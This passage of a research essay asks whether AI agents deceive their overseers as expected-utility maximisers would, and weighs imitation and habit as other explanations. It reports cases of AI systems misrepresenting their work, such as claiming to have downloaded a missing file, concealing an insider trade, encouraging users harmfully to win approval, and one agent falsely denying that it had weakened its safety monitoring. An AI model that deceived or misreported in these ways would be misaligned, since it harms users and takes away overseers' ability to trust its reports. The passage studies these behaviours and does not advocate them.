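This selectivity is what the theory predicts. Deceiving a user helps only if it makes a good rating more likely, and the model deceived only the users for whom this was true. But unlike the factory agent, the model was trained with approval itself as the reward. Its behaviour shows what can happen when designers reward approval as people actually give it, but is weaker evidence about an agent that wants approval only as a means to something else. The users were also simulated, though Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues from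 the same period that found similar but milder effects with real human evaluators.

The researchers' remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the training set. When a second model filtered out bad conversations, the trained model stopped inventing bookings but steered more users away from booking. The original training had barely changed the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

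Later work suggests that training doesn't always change the rate of deception so easily. The base model in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) deceived people in 51 per cent of dialogues when it had an incentive to do so. Training that rewarded business results or successful deception raised this rate by at most 8 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. One form of training for honesty lowered it to 40 per cent. Fine-tuning on dialogues graded for deception made the model's lies more successful, even when the grading was supposed to favour honesty.

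### Paired tests from 2026

A benchmark from October 2026 comes closest to the kind of experiment the theory calls for. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, built 1,532 pairs of tasks from 28 professional settings, such as clinical trials and financial compliance. The two tasks in a pair share the same facts, materials and tools. One has only routine requirements. The other adds an inducement of one of four kinds:

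- *pressure*, such as an editor's warning that a missed deadline may lead to the agent's replacement
- *incentive*, such as a better ranking for good results
- *opportunity*, such as a system that checks only whether the attachments are complete
- *conflict*, such as an order to keep an earlier conclusion that the evidence no longer supports

The agent counts as deceptive if it misrepresents facts it has been shown, for instance by claiming to have downloaded a file after its tool reported that the file didn't exist. Another model, Claude Fable 5, judged the results. Its verdicts matched the combined judgement of human reviewers in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

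Averaged over nine recent models, the rates of deception were:

| Type of task | Routine version | With an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Long projects in which the facts change | 31.3% | 87.0% |
| Using tools and reporting the results | 9.8% | 51.3% |
| Writing and testing code | 9.7% | 37.3% |

Results varied widely between models. On the long projects, Grok 4.5's rate of dishonest behaviour rose from 3.1 per cent without an inducement to 99.6 per cent with one. GPT 5.6-Sol had the lowest rate with an inducement, 47.8 per cent, up from 1.5 per cent without one. Honest behaviour on routine work was therefore a poor predictor of what a model would do when it had something to gain.

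These results support the first prediction and, more loosely, the second. Raising the stakes made deception much more common, but each pair has only two levels, so the benchmark can't show whether deception keeps increasing as the stakes rise further. On the tool-use tasks, incentives had the largest effect on eight of the nine models, and pressure had the smallest on seven. An expected-utility maximiser would value gaining 10 units and avoiding a 10-unit loss equally. But the rewards and penalties in the tasks had no common scale, so incentives may have had more effect than pressure because the rewards seemed larger than the penalties.

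The third prediction also has some support. Weak checks, which lower the chance of exposure, made every model more deceptive on the tool-use tasks. The models also deceived least often in coding, where running a program can expose a false claim. But coding differs from the other tasks in many ways besides how easy it is to check.

The benchmark largely does not test the fourth prediction, because even the routine tasks end in a report that somebody will read. Claude Opus 5 misrepresented its work in 58.3 per cent of the routine long projects, without any added inducement.

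Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 tool-use tasks that contained an incentive, then added pressure, conflict and opportunity one after another. Deception fell from 58.7 to 19.3 per cent, while open refusals rose from 24.2 to 57.0 per cent. This contradicts a simple reading of the theory, in which each addition should leave the agent with at least as much reason to deceive. Many responses contained safety warnings, which suggests that the accumulated inducements made the task look improper. Claude Opus 5 therefore has some disposition to avoid deception, unlike the factory agent, but a single ordinary-looking incentive often fails to trigger it. This explanation is tentative because the experiment used one model and one order of inducements.

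*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a software development benchmark, compares neutral, reward and pressure conditions in seven models. Reward and pressure changed how often the models deceived in their own work more than how willing they were to help with openly deceptive requests. The changes varied in direction, and the theory does not explain why a reward for success should make some models more honest.

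Outside published experiments, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had falsely denied weakening its safety monitoring.

### Other explanations

Ambiguous instructions account for much of the resistance to shutdown. They explain less of the deception in DecepEval, because Xu and colleagues checked that every task gave the agent an honest option. The conflict condition is an exception, because an agent that hides contrary evidence when a department insists on its original conclusion may be obeying the department as well as it can. That explanation doesn't apply when the agent is offered a higher ranking for good results, since the offer doesn't include an order to support a particular conclusion.

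Models may also deceive because they imitate people. Carroll and colleagues pointed out that the text models learn from includes novels full of manipulation, which developers can't easily filter out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also lists imitation of human behaviour, alongside reinforcement learning, as a possible source of deception. Byrnes explains language models' apparent concern for approval as imitation too. In a second Fortune article (2026), the researchers who found models protecting one another suggest that the models may be reproducing the human instinct to save loved ones, and even strangers. That would explain why the models did this even though nothing in the task depended on it.

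*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) applies this objection to an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and then concealed the tip from a fictional boss. The prompt didn't tell it to lie but supplied the role and the objective, so the model may have been continuing a familiar kind of story. Each sentence it wrote also became part of the text it was continuing, so once it had described an illegal trade, concealment was a natural way to continue the story.

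The four predictions can't rule out imitation, because people also lie more when they gain from it. A model that had copied this tendency would respond to stakes and risks much as a maximiser does. In unfamiliar situations, an imitator would have no example to follow, while a maximiser could still work out what would sway its overseers. Most of the scenarios in these experiments resemble ordinary office life, so they are poorly suited to telling the two explanations apart.

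The remaining explanation is habit. If developers often reward a model for *seeming* to finish its work, it may learn to report success without considering what the report will achieve. That would account for the high rate of deception in Claude Opus 5's routine projects. The model that Williams and colleagues trained also seems to have acted more from habit than from calculation. When they let it reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful encouragement as good for the user, even when that meant misreading the conversation. Sometimes it reasoned explicitly about misleading people, but again supposedly for their benefit.

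If a model manipulates its overseers out of habit, the incentive to do so acted earlier, during training. Training rewarded reports that won approval and strengthened whatever had produced them. Expected-utility theory may then describe the training process better than the trained model. This matters to overseers because a habit can persist even when their verdict is irrelevant. A heavier penalty for exposure won't deter a model that isn't weighing penalties, but retraining might change its behaviour.

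### Do trained systems maximise expected utility?

Omohundro expected advanced machines to approximately maximise expected utility, because an agent with inconsistent preferences is vulnerable to pointless losses. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides this argument into three claims and rejects all of them.

The first claim is that an agent must satisfy four axioms to be safe from a series of trades that guarantees a loss. Two of them, completeness and transitivity, appeared in Thornley's theorems. The third, independence, requires an agent that prefers A to B to keep that preference when both come with the same chance of some third outcome. The fourth, continuity, requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of C is small enough. Nobody has found a series of trades that exploits every violation of continuity. For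 example, an agent that refuses any risk of a disaster would pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of it as well as a 10 per cent risk, which may be odd but doesn't guarantee a loss.

Like Bostrom, Bales doubts that capable systems would bother to remove inconsistencies that nobody is likely to exploit. Removing them would give limited protection, because a swindler can still lie to the agent. Perfect consistency would also take computing power that the system could use for other things. Companies compete hard, yet they let their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If two of three directors prefer plan X to plan Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, the board's preferences are circular, much like those of Omohundro's traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago, even if every director is perfectly consistent.

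Bales disputes the last claim, that knowing a system maximises expected utility would tell us something useful, because *any* behaviour fits that description if we have enough freedom to choose the utility function. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Its preferences look circular, but it may value a banana most after the first trade and an apple most at the end.

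We could explain why Claude Opus 5 refused more often as inducements were added by giving it a utility function that assigns low utility to exactly that combination, but this function would fit the data without predicting anything. To test properly whether a model maximises expected utility, researchers have to measure its preferences in one setting and then check whether it acts on them in another.

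Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether a model's preferences between pairs of statements are coherent. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from the least to the most desirable. They compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, asking the model to choose 20 times for each comparison. If the model's values are coherent, it should choose a more desirable version over an unrelated statement at least as often as it chooses a less desirable version over that same statement. For example, a model that prefers saving a species to building a park should still prefer saving the species when the plan is more likely to work.

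On average, the models kept all seven versions in order in 59.5 per cent of comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 80.1 per cent with reasoning switched on. Larger models weren't consistently better. GPT-5.4 scored 58.6 per cent with reasoning, while the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3 per cent. The models did understand the statements, since they picked the better version 97.3 per cent of the time when they compared two versions of the same statement directly.

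Ajayi and colleagues used a demanding measure, in which one small dip anywhere in a six-step sequence counts as a failure. If mistakes were independent, a model that went wrong at one step in 27 would score about 80 per cent, and one that went wrong at one step in 12 would score about 60. The models' choices also followed the intended order closely enough to predict choices that the researchers had held back. So the models' preferences have a clear direction, but not the exact ordering that a utility function requires. Consistency varied by subject. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning kept the order every time on life and species but only 47 per cent of the time on religion. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes models' coherence about the economic content of a choice from their ability to ignore its irrelevant features.

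A model's stated preferences may also have no effect on the work it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between outcomes such as different policies or numbers of lives saved. The resulting rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of choices that the researchers had held back. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, accounts of technical failures and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would supposedly fund an outcome that the model ranked high or low.

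| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort instead of none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving a thousand lives didn't improve the models' work, although they could do better when the prompt asked them to. An expected-utility maximiser with those rankings would have tried harder for the outcomes it valued more.

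The offer of a reward in DecepEval might instead work like the plea for effort, as a sign that somebody badly wants success, regardless of how much the model values the reward. The comparison isn't exact, because deciding whether to lie is more like choosing between two outcomes than writing a good essay is. Zhou and Ackerman mention a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did show up in their donation advice and refusals. A direct test would vary whether a successful deceptive report leads to an outcome the model ranks high or one it ranks low, and compare how often the model lies in each case.

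In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks many times and divided models' errors into a systematic part, which recurs in every run, and a random part. The random share grew as models reasoned or acted for longer. They therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They studied older models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini. On easy tasks, though, larger models were more consistent.

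A model that is inconsistent overall can still be predictable in some situations. Grok 4.5, for example, deceived somebody in 99.6 per cent of the long projects that offered an inducement. Choosing between a plain and a slanted report involves one task and one audience, so a model can choose the same way every time without having settled views on religion or maximising anything across the rest of its behaviour.
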